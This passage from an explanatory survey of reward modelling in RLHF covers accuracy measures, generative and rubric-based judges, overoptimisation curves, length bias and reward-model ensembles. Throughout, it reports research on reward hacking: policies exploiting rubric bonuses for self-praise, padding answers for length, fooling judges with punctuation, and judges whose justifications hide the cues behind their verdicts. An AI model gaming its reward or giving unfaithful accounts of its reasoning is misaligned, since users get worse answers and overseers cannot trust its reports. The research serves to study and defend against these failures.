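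where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of ten answers sampled from the policy. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer 0.4 and the rejected one 0.7. If the policy's own answers average 1.0, the item counts as correct, but if they average 0.5, it counts as wrong. The same reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

Shang and colleagues tested the measure on four language models with one to three billion parameters. They trained each with RLOO against 13 reward models, using UltraFeedback prompts and three runs per combination, and again used ArmoRM as a proxy for human preferences. They report that harm-aware accuracy typically predicts the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy does, but that the Spearman correlation stays below 0.4 and is sometimes negative. The table shows correlations calculated from their published scores. The "loss"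 columns give the share of the best available gain that a team would miss by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy.

| Policy | Correlation, plain | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, plain | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

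The improvement comes almost entirely from the two Llama models. For Qwen, the two measures rank the reward models identically, because very few rejected answers score below the average of the untrained base model. For OLMo, the new measure leads to a slightly worse choice. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.40 is also compatible with no relationship. The measure takes little compute compared with a training run, but these results don't justify relying on it.

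Shang and colleagues also followed their theory by giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write, but this did not consistently help. They suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the gold reward for any version of accuracy to predict training results well. For example, neither measure includes how much better one good answer is than another.

When the researchers measured accuracy on a different set of prompts, RewardBench 2, with labels from the same gold reward, its correlations with the gain in gold reward were negative. Wen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they had GPT-4o rewrite some of the test prompts. The more prompts it rewrote, the less well accuracy predicted the results of PPO. Rewording had less effect on how well accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N.

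### Why the policy and the optimiser belong in the description

Two of the 13 reward models in this experiment had almost the same plain accuracy. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B ranked 82.6%. The table shows how much the gold reward changed when each trained the four policies.

| Policy | InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B |
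|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | +0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | +0.390 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | +0.241 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | +2.203 |

The InternLM2 reward model was the best of all 13 for training OLMo, but the smaller Llama model performed disastrously after training with it. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model's answer to the original model's in only 0.9% of comparisons, so the collapse was not specific to the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the collapse, since it was 85.0% for the InternLM2 reward model and 85.2% for the Skywork one. Shang and colleagues do not explain the collapse.

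Changing the optimiser can also reverse the ranking of two reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small the gaps between its rewards, while RLOO can learn faster from a less accurate one. GRPO removes some of the disadvantage of small gaps but still depends on their relative sizes and on which answers the policy samples. Saying that one reward model is better than another is therefore incomplete without specifying the policy and optimiser, and a leaderboard with a single score per reward model includes neither. A team can measure accuracy and reward variance on its own policy's answers before training, which might rule out some poor candidates. To choose among the rest, it would still need short training runs with its own policy and optimiser, checked against something other than the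 reward.

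## Reward models that write out their reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, writes a comparison, and ends with a verdict on which answer is better. Most of the reward models discussed so far output only a number, so an engineer can't tell whether the Rayleigh answer scored highly for its physics or its length. Engineers can read a written comparison, and it can include steps that help the model judge, such as counting words or reworking a calculation. Researchers therefore expected generative reward models to depend less on superficial features and so be harder for a policy to exploit.

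### Training for the right verdict

*RM-R1* (2025) describes a training process with two stages. A chat model first learns to imitate high-quality written judgements. Imitation alone tends to make it overfit to patterns in those examples, so engineers then apply reinforcement learning on preference pairs. *S2J* (2025) gives the usual reward for this stage:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat l = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

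Here $l$ is the label and $\hat l$ is the model's verdict. *J1* (2025) also tries a stricter version, which gives the point only if the model picks the right answer whichever order the two answers are shown in, so a model that always picks the first one gets nothing. Under either version, a correct verdict gets full marks even if the reason given for it is bad.

The same all-or-nothing reward works well for maths problems, because faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number, but a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that correct maths answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3 pairs, however, the critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a small version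 of RM-R1. In one example, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the better organised one. The human annotator had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

Some of a judge's correct verdicts may be lucky guesses. Suppose it finds the real reason on some pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. If its overall accuracy is $a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/a$ of its correct verdicts, which is a third at 75% accuracy.

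### Two judges with the same accuracy

*R-Align*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues at the AI company StepFun and two Chinese universities, tested whether such flaws affect the policy. They used two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train separate copies of Qwen3-8B with PPO. Another model had already written a reference answer for each prompt. The policy received +1 if the reward model preferred the policy's answer to the reference and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the reference automatically received −1.

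| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy's average score on downstream tests kept improving, but with RRM-32B it collapsed.

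The last two columns show what Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts that rest on a wrong reason. In their example, a user froze during a presentation. One answer sympathises and lists advice in bullet points. The other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but only because bullet points are easy to scan. A policy trained against this reward model could win by putting the unsympathetic answer into bullet points.

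The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are right:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3 this gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B, although their accuracies differ by less than a point.

The researchers checked the reward model's reasons against reference reasons that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for every pair. Gemini then picked out the decisive factors in each reference and checked whether the reward model's reason included them. Vague reasons, such as one answer being "more detailed", did not count.

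If RRM-32B's lucky verdicts on HelpSteer3 came only from random guessing, they would make up about 34% of its correct verdicts, but the measured share was 59%. The model may have relied on cues that often agree with the labels, such as tidy formatting. Some of its reasons may also have been sound but different from the reference.

### How well fidelity predicts the trained policy

Lai and colleagues correlated both measures with the average downstream score of the trained policies. The analysis appears to cover seven reward models: RRM-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and two further-trained versions of each Qwen model. The 95% intervals use Fisher's method with $n = 7$.

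| Benchmark | Correlation, accuracy | 95% interval | Correlation, fidelity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | −0.52 to 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| PPE human preferences | 0.22 | −0.64 to 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.76 to 0.99 |

The correlations for fidelity are high even at the lower ends of their intervals, but the contrast with accuracy depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlation on every benchmark, but six reward models are too few to establish the difference. Even so, there was some warning of the collapse in RRM-32B's reasons, but none in its accuracy.

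There are also reasons to be cautious about the measure itself. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for RewardBench 2 and PPE after being given the label and told to explain why it was right. For HelpSteer3 it merged the annotators' comments, which ties the references more closely to human judgement. Gemini 3 Pro also has the lowest rate of spurious correctness in the paper, between 1.6 and 5.6%, but it graded itself against its own references. The researchers compared its grading with human annotators' on 53 cases, all from one reward model and one benchmark, and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90). They acknowledge that a preference can have several valid reasons, but argue that strong models from other companies also score well, which they take as a sign that good judges converge on similar reasons. Nobody outside the team has yet reproduced the correlation with downstream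 results.

### Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

Two methods produced the further-trained models in that comparison. One gave the usual reward for a correct verdict. The other, also called R-Align, rewarded a correct verdict only if the reason also matched the reference, which the open model GPT-OSS-120B checked. The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed before and after training against each reward model. The mean covers eight benchmarks.

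| Reward model | Mean | AIME 2025 | IFBench | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.9 | 67.6 | 32.0 | 72.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 64.8 | 35.0 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| 8B, verdict only | 57.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 | 84.3 | 53.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 64.2 | 26.9 | 89.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1 | 64.1 | 29.6 | 83.7 | 51.0 |
| 14B, verdict only | 59.4 | 64.8 | 31.6 | 88.1 | 55.9 |
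| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 67.2 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 60.2 |

With the 8B reward model trained on verdicts alone, the mean score across the eight benchmarks rose by 3.7 points, but only three of them improved. These were WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge, which test general conversation and use language models as judges. Scores fell on all of the other five, which check answers with a key or a program. The largest drop was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, where the score went from 67.6 to 58.3, or about three fewer correct answers.

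Training on verdicts had raised that reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, yet the policy trained against it did slightly worse on average than the one trained against the original Qwen3-8B. The R-Align versions produced the policies with the highest average scores at both sizes. There was still a trade-off, since the policy trained against the 8B version had the lowest IFBench score in the table, five points below the starting policy.

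The verdict-only models also fit poorly with the claim that higher fidelity predicts better results. The 14B model's fidelity fell on all three benchmarks, but its policy's mean score rose by 0.3 points. The 8B model's fidelity rose on two of the three, but its policy's mean score fell by 0.5 points. Differences this small may be noise, and the table doesn't report the spread between runs.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) on Alibaba's Qwen team reached similar conclusions in the same month using reasons written by people. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, they had GPT-5 split HelpSteer3 annotators' comments into separate points, then measured the share of these points that appeared among a judge's five main reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's share was almost 50% lower. One prompt asked for advertisements within a limit of 100, and both models chose the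 right answer. o3 noticed that the other answer exceeded the limit and didn't name the product, while o3-mini praised the winner's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters".

In one set of experiments, training on verdicts alone lowered the share of matching reasons from 25% to 21%, while rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised it to 37%. Comments that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and almost disappeared under the combined reward. Rewarding reasons alone did not work, because the model's verdicts then contradicted its reasoning. A chat model trained with the combined version as its reward scored 69.1 on Arena-Hard v2's creative writing prompts, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only version. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping confidence intervals.

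Human reasons are expensive to collect, but in experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a language model was much less reliable at judging whether a critique was sound when it wasn't shown a human one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged about 73% of critiques correctly without a human critique and about 92% when it compared their main points with one, though the test had only 49 examples. *Judging the Justification* (2026) nevertheless proposes training without reference reasons. Its method checks whether each rationale is valid and supports the verdict, then trains the model to prefer the stronger of two rationales for the same correct verdict. The paper reports better results than strong generative judges on several benchmarks.

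### Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

A judge could pick an answer because it is longer and then write an excellent reason for the choice. Its fidelity score would be perfect, because the score compares texts and doesn't test what caused the verdict.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tests this by swapping irrelevant cues attached to the answers, then counting how often the verdict flips and how often the written justification mentions the cue. The justifications often left it out. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude mentioned the cue less than open-weight models but were no less biased. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) places such results alongside earlier findings that language models use hidden hints to answer questions and omit them from their explanations.

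Writing out reasons evidently still helps many judges, even if the text isn't a complete account of the decision. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict with no explanation. On harder comparisons, weaker models often deteriorated badly, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. Judges also fail to use some of the information available to them. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on comparisons where the more attractive answer is the worse one. The judges agreed with human labels only 46% of the time, while small classifiers applied to their internal activations reached 85%.

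Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for finding text that gets a high score from the judge, and such text can be very simple. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o marked punctuation-only answers as correct up to 35% of the time, but judges trained to resist such answers almost never did.

### Rubric-based rewards

A rubric lists specific things for the judge to check. For the blue-sky prompt, it might assign 5 points for naming Rayleigh scattering, 3 for mentioning that blue light scatters more than red, and 2 for using one sentence. An answer that meets only the first two criteria earns 8 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.8. Teams use such rewards in fields like medicine, where a good answer has many parts and there is no answer key.

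In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers also measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

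Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required claim, or discussed a related topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance encouraged long answers with more claims, including false ones. They haven't tested this by changing the rubrics, and each setting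 had only one training run.

They also propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable the same answers become without it. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, the gap's movement correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. It also indicated a stopping time within 100 steps of the panel's best score, while the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

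Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately made the reward faulty by adding 0.5 to the score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the score without this bonus separately. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

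The damage appeared on one benchmark but not on another. Training Qwen3-4B with the self-praise bonus lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, while clean training raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising model scored 10.5, higher than the cleanly trained model's 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model that judges Arena-Hard gave higher scores to the learned style.

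*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes exploitation harder by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Omitting 30 to 50% of the rubric worked best. Dropout can't supply a missing criterion, so if nothing in the rubric penalises false claims, the reward won't either. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fill such gaps before training by simulating how a policy would exploit the rubric and revising it to catch the defects that appear. Its protection depends on how well the simulation predicts what the real policy will do.

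## When the reward rises and the answers get worse

During the PPO run against RRM-32B, the reward rose steadily while the policy's downstream scores collapsed. Engineers call this overoptimisation, which means training against a proxy reward after the gold reward, the quality the proxy stands for, has stopped rising. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns high rewards on new prompts too, but the rewards no longer match what users want. One of his examples is a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

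### How training selects for errors

Suppose annotators compared answers of one to three sentences about why the sky is blue and usually preferred the fuller one. A reward model fitted to their labels will tend to score longer answers higher. Training against it makes longer answers more common, until the policy writes ten paragraphs on a question that needs one. The preference data contain almost no answers that long, so the reward model has to extrapolate, and some of its scores will be much too high and others much too low. Each policy-gradient update makes the overrated answers more probable and the underrated ones less probable, so after many updates most of the reward model's errors on the policy's answers are overestimates, even if the errors averaged zero at the start.

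Selection inflates scores even when all the answers are familiar. If 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is too high by 1.77 on average. With 1,000 answers, the average excess is 3.24. But the highest-scoring answer is no worse than the others, so this alone can't explain a decline in quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the same point more generally. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a case Wen and colleagues also analysed, the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. When quality and noise have equal variance, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy. The gold reward can fall only if the relation between the two rewards changes as the policy changes, as happens when extra length stops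 improving answers. Both effects are forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The slower rise is called "regressional" and the fall "extremal".

### The simulated experiment of 2022

Measuring these effects precisely takes more human labels than most teams can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. This gold reward model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

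They describe the gold reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The starting policy has a gold reward of zero. The constant $a$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $b$ sets how quickly that rate falls. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for $N = 16$ and 10 for $N = 60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different curves. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the gold reward up to $N = 60{,}000$.

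With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the slope of the reinforcement-learning curve, $a - b - b\log d$, reaches zero at $\log d = 1.5$. The gold reward therefore peaks at $d = 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. It returns to zero at $\log d = a/b = 2.5$, where $d = 12.2$ and the KL divergence is about 148. In the experiments, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$, so the last column assumes that it rises by 1 for each unit of $d$.

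| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | 8.0 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 | 12.2 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 | 15.0 |

The proxy reward rises as smoothly after the policy's peak as before it, so it doesn't show when the policy starts getting worse. At $d = 15$ the proxy reward is at its highest, but the policy is worse than when training began.

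Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while $a$ hardly changed. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 is enough to move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raise the gold reward there from 1.79 to 3.09.

More preference data also helped, though its effect on $a$ and $b$ was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no higher gold reward than one, but a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially higher reward. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. This doesn't conflict with the large differences between equally accurate reward models described earlier, because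 all the reward models in this study shared an architecture and a source of labels.

PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same improvement. A KL divergence of 10 is extreme for best-of-N but can be an early stage of a PPO run, so engineers can't use one method's safe limit for the other. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods were much more similar, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

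The experiment uses its gold reward model to define quality, so it leaves out errors that come from differences between what annotators choose and what users want. With human labels, the answers could start to get worse for users while still improving by the annotators' standards.

### Later tests of the curves

Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall of the gold reward with open models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found it with the Pythia models, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it with Meta's OPT models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. The pattern also appears in DPO, which a later section discusses.

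There is less evidence about policy size. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The larger policy, with six billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) still cites this comparison as the evidence that policy size matters little. It adds one result from DPO-type training, where a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with one billion. Results from so few sizes cannot show how the largest current chat models behave.

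The effect of preference data is now clearer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. Their theory says that the possible gain is of order

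$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. The limit should therefore grow with $\log M$. A lower one wastes information in the preference data, and a higher one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

With noise-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. A curve based on $\log M$ fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. As $M$ rises from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only 40%.

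Aouad and colleagues also reweighted sampled answers to approximate the ideal result of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, and found the same growth. They didn't train a policy or use human labels. PPO can reach answers that the starting model would hardly ever produce in 8,192 attempts, so the recommended limit may not apply to PPO.

### Longer answers as a source of reward

Length is the clearest example of a feature that raises the reward without a matching gain in quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which the prompt makes one answer deliberately worse. The researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose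 within each group. Answers in the same group are nearly equal in length, so greater length can explain very little of any increase within it.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers near a target number of tokens. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The last column shows the result of taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model, without any training.

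| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, PPO | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On WebGPT, only 2% of the increase in reward came from anything other than a shift to longer answers. That figure is a little unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share not explained by length was still small, at 15%.

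The length-only reward nearly matched the learned reward model's win rate, although it did not depend on what the answers said. Part of its success may come from a preference for longer answers among the simulated annotators, which a later section discusses. But on WebGPT, the policy trained for length beat the longest-of-eight method even though its answers were shorter, averaging 118 tokens against 141, so training for length must also have changed something else about them. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

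The bias came largely from the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, but its accuracy was just 61.5%. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation fell to −0.13 and accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. So this reward model had mostly learned to prefer longer answers. On RLCD, balancing only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. Changes to PPO worked no better. A direct penalty on length stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets.

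Newer reward models can have the same weakness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a standard reward model based on Gemma-2B on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with answer length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface features that can affect scores, including paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words copied from the prompt.

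Several methods try to remove these features from the reward. ODIN, as described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), trains one output for quality and another for length, then discards the length output before policy training. Other methods penalise the correlation between reward and length, but this removes only linear dependence, according to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025). A reward model that prefers medium-length answers to both short and long ones can show zero correlation with length even though length affects its scores. Each method also covers only the features its designers thought of. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length in DPO-type training did not prevent overoptimisation and might have made it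 worse.

### The KL penalty and rare, extreme errors

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, the usual defence against overoptimisation, acted much like stopping training early. Training settled at a lower divergence, but the penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given divergence. Coste and colleagues used a single reward model trained with 25% of its labels flipped, and needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which also prevented much of the improvement.

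A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes extremely large errors too often. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. Suppose the reward model overrates a share $1/t^2$ of the starting model's answers by more than $t$ points. One answer in a million is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises its average reward by at least about 1 point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006.

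When the errors are larger, the same gain requires even less divergence. One answer in ten billion has an error above 100,000. If the policy gives these answers once in 100,000 attempts, the average reward again rises by at least 1, and the divergence is about 0.0001. For any penalty coefficient, some policy of this kind has a very high reward and almost no penalty, while its answers are no better on average than the starting model's.

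This can't happen when the errors are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1, about three answers in ten million have an error above 5. Giving such answers once in a thousand attempts adds about 0.007 to the divergence and raises the reward by only 0.005. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the true quality arbitrarily high.

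To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the seven-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. An ordinary policy could raise the score far more with the same divergence.

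Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely for those reward models, though larger samples or other reward models might reveal heavier tails. The theorem shows that the harmful policies exist, but training may not find them, because it can reinforce a one-in-a-million answer only after sampling it. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the danger, since no error can then be arbitrarily large.

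Ordinary overoptimisation can still occur when errors have light tails, because the guarantee also requires errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably violate this condition. For example, a reward model that overrates length will make larger errors as padding makes answers longer and worse.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an engineer can train several and distrust answers they disagree on. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores. Suppose all five give one answer a score of 1, while a second answer gets 6 from one model and 0 from the other four. Taking the mean puts the second answer ahead, 1.2 to 1. Taking the minimum puts the first ahead, 1 to 0, and so does subtracting half the variance from the mean,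 1 to −1.68.

In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation, even with 25% of the labels flipped. The plain mean did overoptimise with flipped labels. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty only reduced the decline in gold reward. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, eliminated the decline without noticeably reducing performance.

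These experiments favoured ensembles because the simulated labels contained random errors, which affect each reward model differently, but no bias shared by all the annotators. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

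Their scores for optimised answers differed much more. In best-of-16 selection, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful answers. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further. Reward models that shared a pretraining run with the one used for selection gave the selected answers higher scores than the others did, which suggests that the shared pretraining had given them some of the same errors.

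Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both worked better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated the problem. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. All the reward models in an ensemble gave these habits high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

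Ensembles also need scores on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry loss allows each reward model to add a different constant to its scores for a prompt, which would make a minimum or median across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Running five reward models takes more memory and time than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* put three outputs on one shared model and reached similar gold rewards to a full ensemble of three. Weight averaging merges the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one model. The best-known version is WARM, which *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses as a baseline, averaging six reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) credits parameter averaging with more reliable scores on unfamiliar answers. But the merged model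 no longer shows where its components disagreed, so an engineer can't penalise disagreement. The reward models must also normally come from the same pretrained model for their parameters to be compatible, which excludes the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Retraining the reward model

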